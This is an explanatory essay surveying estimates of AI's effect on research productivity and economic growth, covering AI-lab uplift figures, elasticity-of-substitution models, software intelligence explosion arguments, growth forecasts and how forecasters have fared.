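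Rush seems right that the evidence is weak. Nobody has measured how wordy Anthropic's code is, and the trial figures come from ten people using models more than a year older. Low-value code is even harder to measure. But even Rush's pessimistic numbers give an uplift of 1.6, which is a large gain for a whole research staff.

### Anthropic's lower estimate

Anthropic estimated a smaller effect on its progress. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that technical staff put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. But it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about a 40-fold gain in productivity.

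According to Kwa, a laboratory can be less than twice as fast even when its researchers' uplift is above 2. But Anthropic puts the uplift needed to double the speed of progress at 40, far above Greenblatt's 5.3. If progress rises as a power of uplift, 40 implies an exponent on labour of about 0.19, or 0.25 if a third of progress comes from larger training runs. Both are below the lowest value Greenblatt considers plausible. A fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's numbers and 1.75 times as fast on Greenblatt's.

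Anthropic didn't publish the estimates behind its figure. Some of the gap may come from diminishing returns to research, which Anthropic mentions and Greenblatt's rule leaves out. Greenblatt also suspects that the survey mostly captured a general impression, so 40 on its scale might correspond to a much smaller real uplift.

The code figures also make the fourfold answer look high. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in the first quarter of 2026 and got a median of four. At that time, people were merging 5.8 times as much code as before. With f = 0.5 and σ = 1, that gives an uplift of 2.4 from coding. To reach four, AI would have had to make all their other work 2.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's own guess in April was about 1.55. METR suspected that the survey answers had been too high, in comments that Anthropic printed in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

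In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic still put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace and said the gains were mostly in engineering, with less in research judgement.

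## Returns by field: remote work, physical work and research

Anthropic's gains came mostly from engineering, one kind of work in an unusual company. Across the economy, the return to automating a kind of work depends on its share of all work, how easily it can substitute for other work, and how soon AI can do it well. Remote work, meaning work people can do from a computer at home, is the largest category that software could take over without robots.

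### Automating all remote work

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI calculated what would happen to output if AI did all remote work. He divides labour into remote work (R) and all other work (N), and combines them with the same kind of function that underlies the uplift formula:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output and A is overall productivity. The weight on remote work, α, is 34%, the remote share of tasks in the O*NET database. Barnett represents automation as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in R, which would take tens of billions of AI workers in data centres. By his estimate, ten billion of them working without pause would need about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips. He also assumes that half the people who lose remote work move to other jobs, which raises N by about a quarter.

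Barnett reports that output would roughly double at σ = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at σ = 10. This table applies his formula to other values of σ.

| σ | Output with 100 times as much remote work | Output with 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 2 | 17 times | 130 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times |

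When σ is below 1, the second tenfold increase in AI workers adds almost nothing, because in-person work limits output. Much of the gain then comes from displaced workers moving to in-person work. At σ = 0.5, output would rise 1.5-fold if none of them moved and 2.3-fold if all of them did.

Barnett thinks the higher values of σ are more likely, mainly because of evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working remotely, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and mid-2020, and much of that fall came from millions of people stopping work. He argues that output should have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were strong complements. Fitting the formula to US data gives σ of about 12.9, though he says to take this figure with "a huge grain of salt".

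The pandemic is weak evidence about σ. An accountant working from home still does accounting, so the pandemic mostly shows that many office jobs can be done remotely. It shows little about whether more accounting could make up for less nursing. Barnett accepts that the pandemic might instead show that people could always have done far more tasks remotely, but says his conclusion would still hold because AI could then take over more work. However, a larger remote share raises output much less than a higher σ does. Jobs that can be done entirely from home account for about 46% of US wages, according to a study by Dingel and Neiman. With α at 46% and σ at 0.5, output would rise 2.6-fold, far short of tenfold.

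His other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled labour, which gives a range of 1 to 3. The true value may be nearer 4, because studies with low estimates seem more likely to get published. These estimates at least concern two different kinds of work, but they come from gradual changes in the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and σ could be much lower after a hundredfold increase in one group. A doubling of output is therefore the safer estimate. Even that requires AI to do every remote task, while the best model in November 2026 passed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

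### How a sector can become more productive and shrink

Farming made up most of output in many pre-industrial societies but is now 1–2% of output in the US. Its share shrank because people don't want ten times as much food when it becomes ten times cheaper.

Suppose people spend half their income on food, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between food and other goods is 0.5, and farms become ten times as productive. Food then costs a tenth as much relative to other goods, and the ratio of food to other goods that people buy rises about 3.2 times (the square root of ten). Food's share of spending falls from 50% to 24%, and to 9% after another tenfold improvement.

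The gains to the whole economy shrink too. The first tenfold improvement in farming multiplies total output by 2.3, the second by 1.4, and all later ones together by at most 1.2. Most of the gain comes from freeing people to make other things. Real farming shrank further than this example suggests, because people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

If σ is 2, the same arithmetic describes textiles in the Industrial Revolution. When cloth becomes ten times cheaper, people buy 100 times as much of it, and its share of spending rises from 50% to 91%.

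Automating remote work could raise or lower its share of income. In Barnett's model, a hundredfold increase in remote work cuts its share from 34% to 0.6% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work, is 0.5, and raises it to 96% if σ is 10. If competition kept prices close to costs, an AI industry that had taken over all remote work could nearly double output and still earn less than 1% of national income, so its revenue would be a poor guide to its value.

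### Research or all other work

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described faster science as one of AI's main benefits. Ege Erdil and Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to add much more to growth by doing ordinary work than by doing research. They accept, though, that a technology that could do all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year.

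Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is historical. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research contributed about the same amount, so research accounted for about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

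They also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. If these ratios held for large changes, ten times as much labour would raise output fourfold, while ten times as much research would raise it by about a third. A method that credits research with all growth in total factor productivity gives 0.3% for research, in which case ten times as much research would double output.

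This comparison leaves out how small the research workforce is. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI workforce large enough to multiply all labour by ten could instead multiply research labour about 180-fold. That would raise output 1.9-fold using the lower figure for research and 4.8-fold using the higher one, compared with fourfold from spreading the AI workers across all jobs. Nobody has observed a 180-fold increase, and these ratios would probably fall long before research labour grew that much. Still, we can't tell from research's historical share of growth alone how much a vast increase in research would add.

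Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are hard to automate. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and writing grant applications. They judge that AI could do only six of them with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The rest need manual work, laboratory equipment or long coordination with other people. An AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, so they expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it automates science.

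Their prediction looks better for medicine than for AI research. In March 2025 they could still point out that AI coding tools had produced no dramatic acceleration. By late 2026 METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research may be an exception because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and gain a large competitive advantage by automating it.

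### When better software leads to still better software

AI research is also unusual because the AI it produces could do more AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI can do all of a company's research, and better software halves the computing needed to run each AI researcher, the company can run twice as many on the same chips to look for the next improvement. In an "intelligence explosion", this loop would keep speeding up until years of progress took months.

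Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson measure the balance between the two forces with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, each takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

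Chan and colleagues show the mathematics. Software efficiency (A) improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is research effort, λ measures how much more a larger workforce discovers in a given time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

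One example uses averages from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. If β were 2, r would be 0.7, each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long as the one before, and nine doublings would take 30 years.

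### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning run from well below 1 to above 2. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

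Counting papers is a rough method because it misses ideas that language researchers borrow from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, a technique from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated research effort from OpenAI's growth. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. These figures give an r of about 0.95, just below the threshold.

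Both methods also reflect a period when companies were buying far more chips each year. In a loop driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips for their experiments doesn't. Ho and Whitfill assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between researchers and compute, and again give compute a weight of two-thirds. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26%. Under these assumptions, every estimate of r is divided by three, and the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

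A σ below 1 is worse for the loop, because the number of chips then sets a ceiling on research effort, whatever the value of r. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for substitution between workers and machines in US manufacturing. They calculate that at this value the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. If σ is well above 1, AI researchers can replace many experiments with careful thought, and the higher estimates of r apply.

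Nobody knows the value of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that compute would prevent an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve those methods.

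Ho and Whitfill propose settling this with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. The companies best placed to run such trials also have the most to lose by giving researchers too few chips.

### Evidence from 2026

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho revised his estimate of software efficiency growth to about tenfold a year, though he considers anything from 2 to 50 times plausible. Earlier estimates of r used threefold growth, which Eth and Davidson had already criticised as too low. With the same research effort, tenfold growth would roughly double r.

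But Ho also found a reason to lower the estimate. Some improvements help much more in large training runs. In one study, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolated to the size of leading models in 2024 and 2025, the total gain from LSTMs to modern Transformers exceeded 20,000-fold, and two changes accounted for most of it. That is a long extrapolation, because the study tested no runs near that size. Still, much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may have come from using a few old ones with more chips. Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

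Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which making software about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assume that the return to research is 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Under that assumption, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5).

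Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the uplift from AI has actually grown by about 9% per point on the index. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies could not show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, since staff probably overestimated their uplift and labour is only part of what research needs.

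This conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. A more realistic uplift of 2 to 2.8, close to Kwa's estimates from Anthropic's code, gives 4% to 6.5% per point. That is still below the 7% threshold, but only slightly at the upper end.

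The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which would be unlikely if the agents weren't helping.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. AI could also get much better at improving its own code and test scores without getting much better at most other work, in which case the acceleration would have little effect on the economy.

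### Fields where a computer can check the answer

AI improves fastest when it can try something, find out quickly whether it worked and try again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any near-term acceleration to favour software, games and mathematics over messier work.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, is the clearest case. It used to take experts years. Anthropic gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Human proofs can also be too long for one person to check easily, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, which runs to thousands of pages. AI agents that write proofs for a computer to check can fail any number of times with little harm, because the checker rejects every faulty step.

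Speeding up a field doesn't guarantee a large return. Mathematics employs few people, and a thousandfold increase in checked proofs would add little to output unless other work could use them. Software verification has a more direct use, since proving that a program can't crash avoids the cost of crashes.

### Drug development

Experiments in biology take longer to produce results. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems in such fields may have to learn from real-world results that are slow, noisy or expensive. Drug testing is the extreme example, because some effects on patients take months or years to appear and more computing can't speed them up.

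Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI eliminated the other four years, development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, because AI doesn't speed up the trials.

AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. If AI raised the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. This gain may be worth more than faster laboratory work, but it is harder to measure because researchers would have to wait for the trial results to learn whether AI's choices were better.

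Manufacturing and delivery add further delays. Chan and colleagues contrast viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to make, distribute and give to each patient. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in a day, most of that work would remain.

### Physical work

Physical work makes up most of the 66% of tasks that Barnett classed as non-remote. He thinks AI may automate much knowledge work first, because general-purpose robots have improved more slowly than language models. Robots also need to be reliable. One that packed car parts with 96% success would leave 40 failures for someone to fix in a shift of 1,000 parts.

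Robots are also harder to multiply than software. A company can start a thousand more copies of an agent within minutes if it has the chips, but every extra robot takes factory capacity, materials and maintenance. A robot has to practise in real time unless a simulation is good enough to replace training in the real world.

Physical work could eventually offer the largest returns. In Barnett's model, if σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work, is 0.5 and remote work has already grown 100-fold, increasing it another tenfold raises output by less than 1%, while doubling the productivity of all other work nearly doubles output. If σ is well above 1, expanding remote work remains the better investment.

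### Whether the gains lie in a few domains

Some analysts think the most capable models will matter in only a small part of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's impact is already very uneven and will become more so, because many tasks don't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. Their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, built its GDPx benchmark around 11 domains where it expects the best models to matter most, including software engineering, chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, and AI research itself. GDPx leaves out government and real estate, which GDPval covers because of their size.

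The argument from checking fits domains with quick feedback, such as software and chip design, but fits biology and materials science less well, though a rare success there could be worth a great deal. Kan and colleagues picked the domains by judgement, so the benchmark can't show whether they picked the right ones.

AI still completes few of the 206 tasks in GDPx. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November 2026, and by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Some scores are lower because safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting work in biology and cybersecurity. Even so, most of the value that Kan and colleagues expect from these domains has not yet been realized.

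Their argument also covers only the most expensive models, not AI as a whole. If a cheap model can already handle a routine insurance letter, a better one adds little, but the cheap one may still save millions of people some time. The broad automation Erdil and Barnett describe could therefore come mostly from cheaper models, while the best ones are worth their price on a small number of very hard problems.

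## Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth

Forecasts for the whole economy differ far more than estimates for single fields. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to the economist Charles Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, about fifteen times the average US rate over the past 150 years. Most economists' estimates are much closer to Acemoglu's.

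### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, which gives the effect of a small productivity improvement in one part of the economy:

gain in TFP = share of GDP affected × cost saving

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for $5 of every $100 of output, and AI cuts its cost by 10%. The same output now costs 50 cents less to produce, a gain of 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution (σ) has almost no effect when the saving is small, because people were already dividing their spending sensibly and gain little by shifting some of it towards the cheaper tasks.

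According to Acemoglu's sources, language models could considerably speed up tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP. He assumed that firms would find AI worth using on 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. He put the saving on those tasks at 27% of labour costs, the average from two studies of customer support and professional writing. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

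Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds an adoption timeline to Acemoglu's framework, based on how earlier technologies spread. Apollo Academy's (2026) table of published estimates lists the paper's result as 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055.

### The same formula with higher inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but questioned his inputs. The table compares the two calculations and adds an illustration based on evidence from 2026.

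| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | Aghion and Bunel, highest | Illustration for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| Share of that where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 15.6% |

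The first column gives 0.7% instead of 0.66% because Aghion and Bunel use a slightly higher labour share. Their main estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because they triple the exposed share, roughly double the share where AI is worth using and raise the saving by half, and these changes multiply.

Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study of the abilities jobs require, which puts the US figure at around 60%. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, at the prices of the time. The share rises to about 50% within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, as the price of computing had been doing, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel also include the trial in which programmers wrote a web server in 56% less time. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was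 so narrow.

The illustration's 57% saving comes from the earlier calculation that GPT-5.5 would make experts about 2.3 times faster on GDPval tasks, including checking time. That is probably too high for the economy as a whole, because GDPval's assignments are tidier than most work. It raises the gain to about 1.6 percentage points a year, more than 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work tasks people would use AI for already looks too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4.6% Acemoglu estimated for a whole decade. If AI saved 14.4% of the cost of those tasks, the gain would already be about 0.8%. But a task counts as assisted even if AI saved no time on it, and some of the saved time goes to work of little value, so the adoption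 figure is weak evidence of how much people gain from AI.

No inputs can make this formula produce explosive growth. If AI could do every task, firms found it worthwhile to use for all of them and labour became free, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, because labour makes up 57% of costs. The theorem is accurate only for small changes, and free labour would be a very large one. The error is small for the inputs in Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, where the formula gives a gain of 6.8%, compared with 7.3% if tasks are strict complements and 8.1% at σ = 1.

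Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect on productivity growth by comparing it with earlier technologies. Electricity raised productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and digital technology raised it by 0.8 points in the US between 1996 and 2007. A comparable AI wave would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year for a decade. Electricity's gains took about thirty years to appear because factories first had to replace the central drive shaft with separate motors and rearrange their machines. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so the same delay would put AI's gains in the next few years.

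In both of Aghion and Bunel's approaches, the boost to growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare such one-time gains to those from the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but raised its growth only while people were still adopting it. They contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which kept prompting further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. Aghion and Bunel, like Acemoglu, leave research out of their estimates, and so treat AI's gains as one-time.

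### Weak links

Jones expects AI to keep improving rapidly but forecasts modest growth for some time. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and considers an acceleration of growth distinctly possible. But he expects weak links, the scarce tasks that hold back everything else, to delay that acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts that argument.

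Jones and Tonetti show how strong the effect can be by supposing that AI does some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks earn a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Thinking work that people could do remotely earns about a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3, and would more than triple output if σ is 0.75.

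The 19% figure assumes that the output of all other tasks stays fixed, as if the people and equipment replaced by AI stood idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, they would raise the output of those tasks by half, and total output would rise by nearly 80%. Workers need time to learn new jobs, so the actual gain would start nearer 19% and grow as people retrained. The forecast therefore depends as much on how quickly workers change jobs as on what AI can do.

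Jones and Tonetti forecast growth over time with a model in which workers move freely between tasks and automation speeds up research, which in turn produces better machines. In one of their two simulations, machines improve relative to people by about 3.6 percentage points a year, the average for US business since 1950. Growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people by 9.5 points a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040.

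The fast scenario starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are too early even if its logic is right. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Jones's numbers have also changed between versions. Coey quotes a draft from early March 2026 in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100. The figures above come from a version dated 29 March, which Jones and Tonetti call preliminary. According to Bayesian Investor, the newest version lowers σ to 0.2 and puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. A lower σ should slow growth, so some other input must have become considerably more favourable.

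The history of automation is the least secure input. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got those shares by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If automation moved half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people could fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Past automation would then explain much less of past growth and be a weaker guide to AI's effect on growth.

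### GATE and the feedback from investment

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always invests the same share of its output. *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model whose web page Ho asked Claude Code to copy, lets investment respond to what AI can earn. It has three parts:

- Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the quantity of computing adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.
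- Effective compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and effective compute used for running AI determines how many digital workers are available for them.
- Digital workers, people and other capital produce output. Some of that output pays for the next round of investment in AI.

If AI does more of the work, output rises, the economy can afford more chips, and AI can then do still more. This loop slows because expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more per chip than expanding it slowly, and because tasks that AI can't yet do still limit output. A model of the loop can also include a limit from a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

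GATE is a simulator and gives a different growth path for each combination of settings. Simple arithmetic shows why investment matters so much to the result. Once machines do all the work, output grows roughly as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = investment as a share of output ÷ capital per unit of yearly output − depreciation

In Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy, investment is 20% of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and depreciation is 5% a year. With these figures, growth would be only 3% a year. Investing 40% of output would raise it to 11%, and if each machine also produced twice as much, growth would be 27%.

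After full automation, growth stays constant if machine productivity is fixed, which is why models of this kind often predict that growth levels off. GATE models improvements in AI hardware and software but leaves out other technical progress, so discoveries that AI might make in medicine or materials don't feed back into growth. The GATE paper says this omission may make its estimates of AI's effect too conservative. Jones and Tonetti include such discoveries, and in their model growth explodes if AI automates every task.

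Other simplifications make GATE too optimistic. It leaves out the supply of training data, which could run short for work that involves the physical world. It ranks tasks in a single order of difficulty, so AI can do a plumber's tasks as soon as there is enough computing power, even if robotics progresses slowly. It also counts every improvement in software as extra computing power, although a method that lets current models run on less of it might not help them do anything new. Some training steps have to wait for others to finish, which limits how much adding chips can speed up training.

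GATE also assumes a single planner who invests for the benefit of everyone. Real AI companies compete, can't capture all the benefits of their research, and don't know how much compute the next advance will need. The model has optional settings for uncertainty and for benefits that companies don't capture, and both tend to reduce investment. But it has no wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can check it against financial markets. There is also little evidence for many of its main parameters.

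### Which assumptions matter most

| Forecast | Result | Share of human work AI takes over | σ between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year for ten years | 4.6% of GDP within ten years | Plays no role |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year for ten years | 30% of GDP within ten years | Plays no role |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Slowly approaches all | 0.3 |
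| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Growth near 10% by 2040 | Approaches all much faster | 0.3 |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Nearly all that growth needs, by about 2030 | Stops mattering |

Jones and Tonetti's equations can be used to compare the last three forecasts. If capital's share of income stays steady, income per person grows by roughly x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. This formula leaves out two small terms that nearly cancel in their data. By their count, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, which makes x about 1.7%. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.5% a year, close to the actual US rate.

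At the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) that Jones and Tonetti assume, economic growth of 10% a year requires the human share of tasks to fall at a rate (x) of about 7% a year, and growth of 30% requires 21%. At 21% a year, the human share would fall from 19% to 1% in 14 years, compared with more than 170 years at the historical pace. If x stayed at its historical level, σ would have to be about 0.94 for growth to reach 30%, far above the estimates for single production processes. Growth near the top of the forecast range would therefore require automation to speed up about twelvefold, or tasks to be much better substitutes than Jones and Tonetti assume.

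Bayesian Investor expects faster automation than Jones and Tonetti do, predicting that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of the decade and that any remaining weak links, such as energy supplies, will mostly not involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

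Bayesian Investor's argument is weakest on physical work. The main evidence is METR's time horizons, which cover software, and Bayesian Investor simply asserts that the trend carries over. The one comparable trend METR estimated outside computers, for Tesla's driving software, was several times slower. But Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much, so the historical pace they found can't reflect any recent change.

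The effect of AI on research could matter more than any of these assumptions and is the hardest to estimate. If AI makes discoveries easier, the share of human tasks it takes over each year rises by itself, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. They assume each advance makes the next one considerably harder to find, which is one reason growth accelerates slowly in the simulations. The evidence on whether better software can keep producing better software applies to AI research and may not hold for medicine or energy.

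### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasters have answered many precise survey questions about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

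In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. This table shows some of the results. Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
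| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | About $65 billion |

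Todd had been more optimistic than most on both tests. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

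Even forecasters who follow the field closely have soon found their predictions too low. In January, a METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February, after Claude Opus 4.6, the employee raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

Forecasts for shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. None of their forecasts was much too high.

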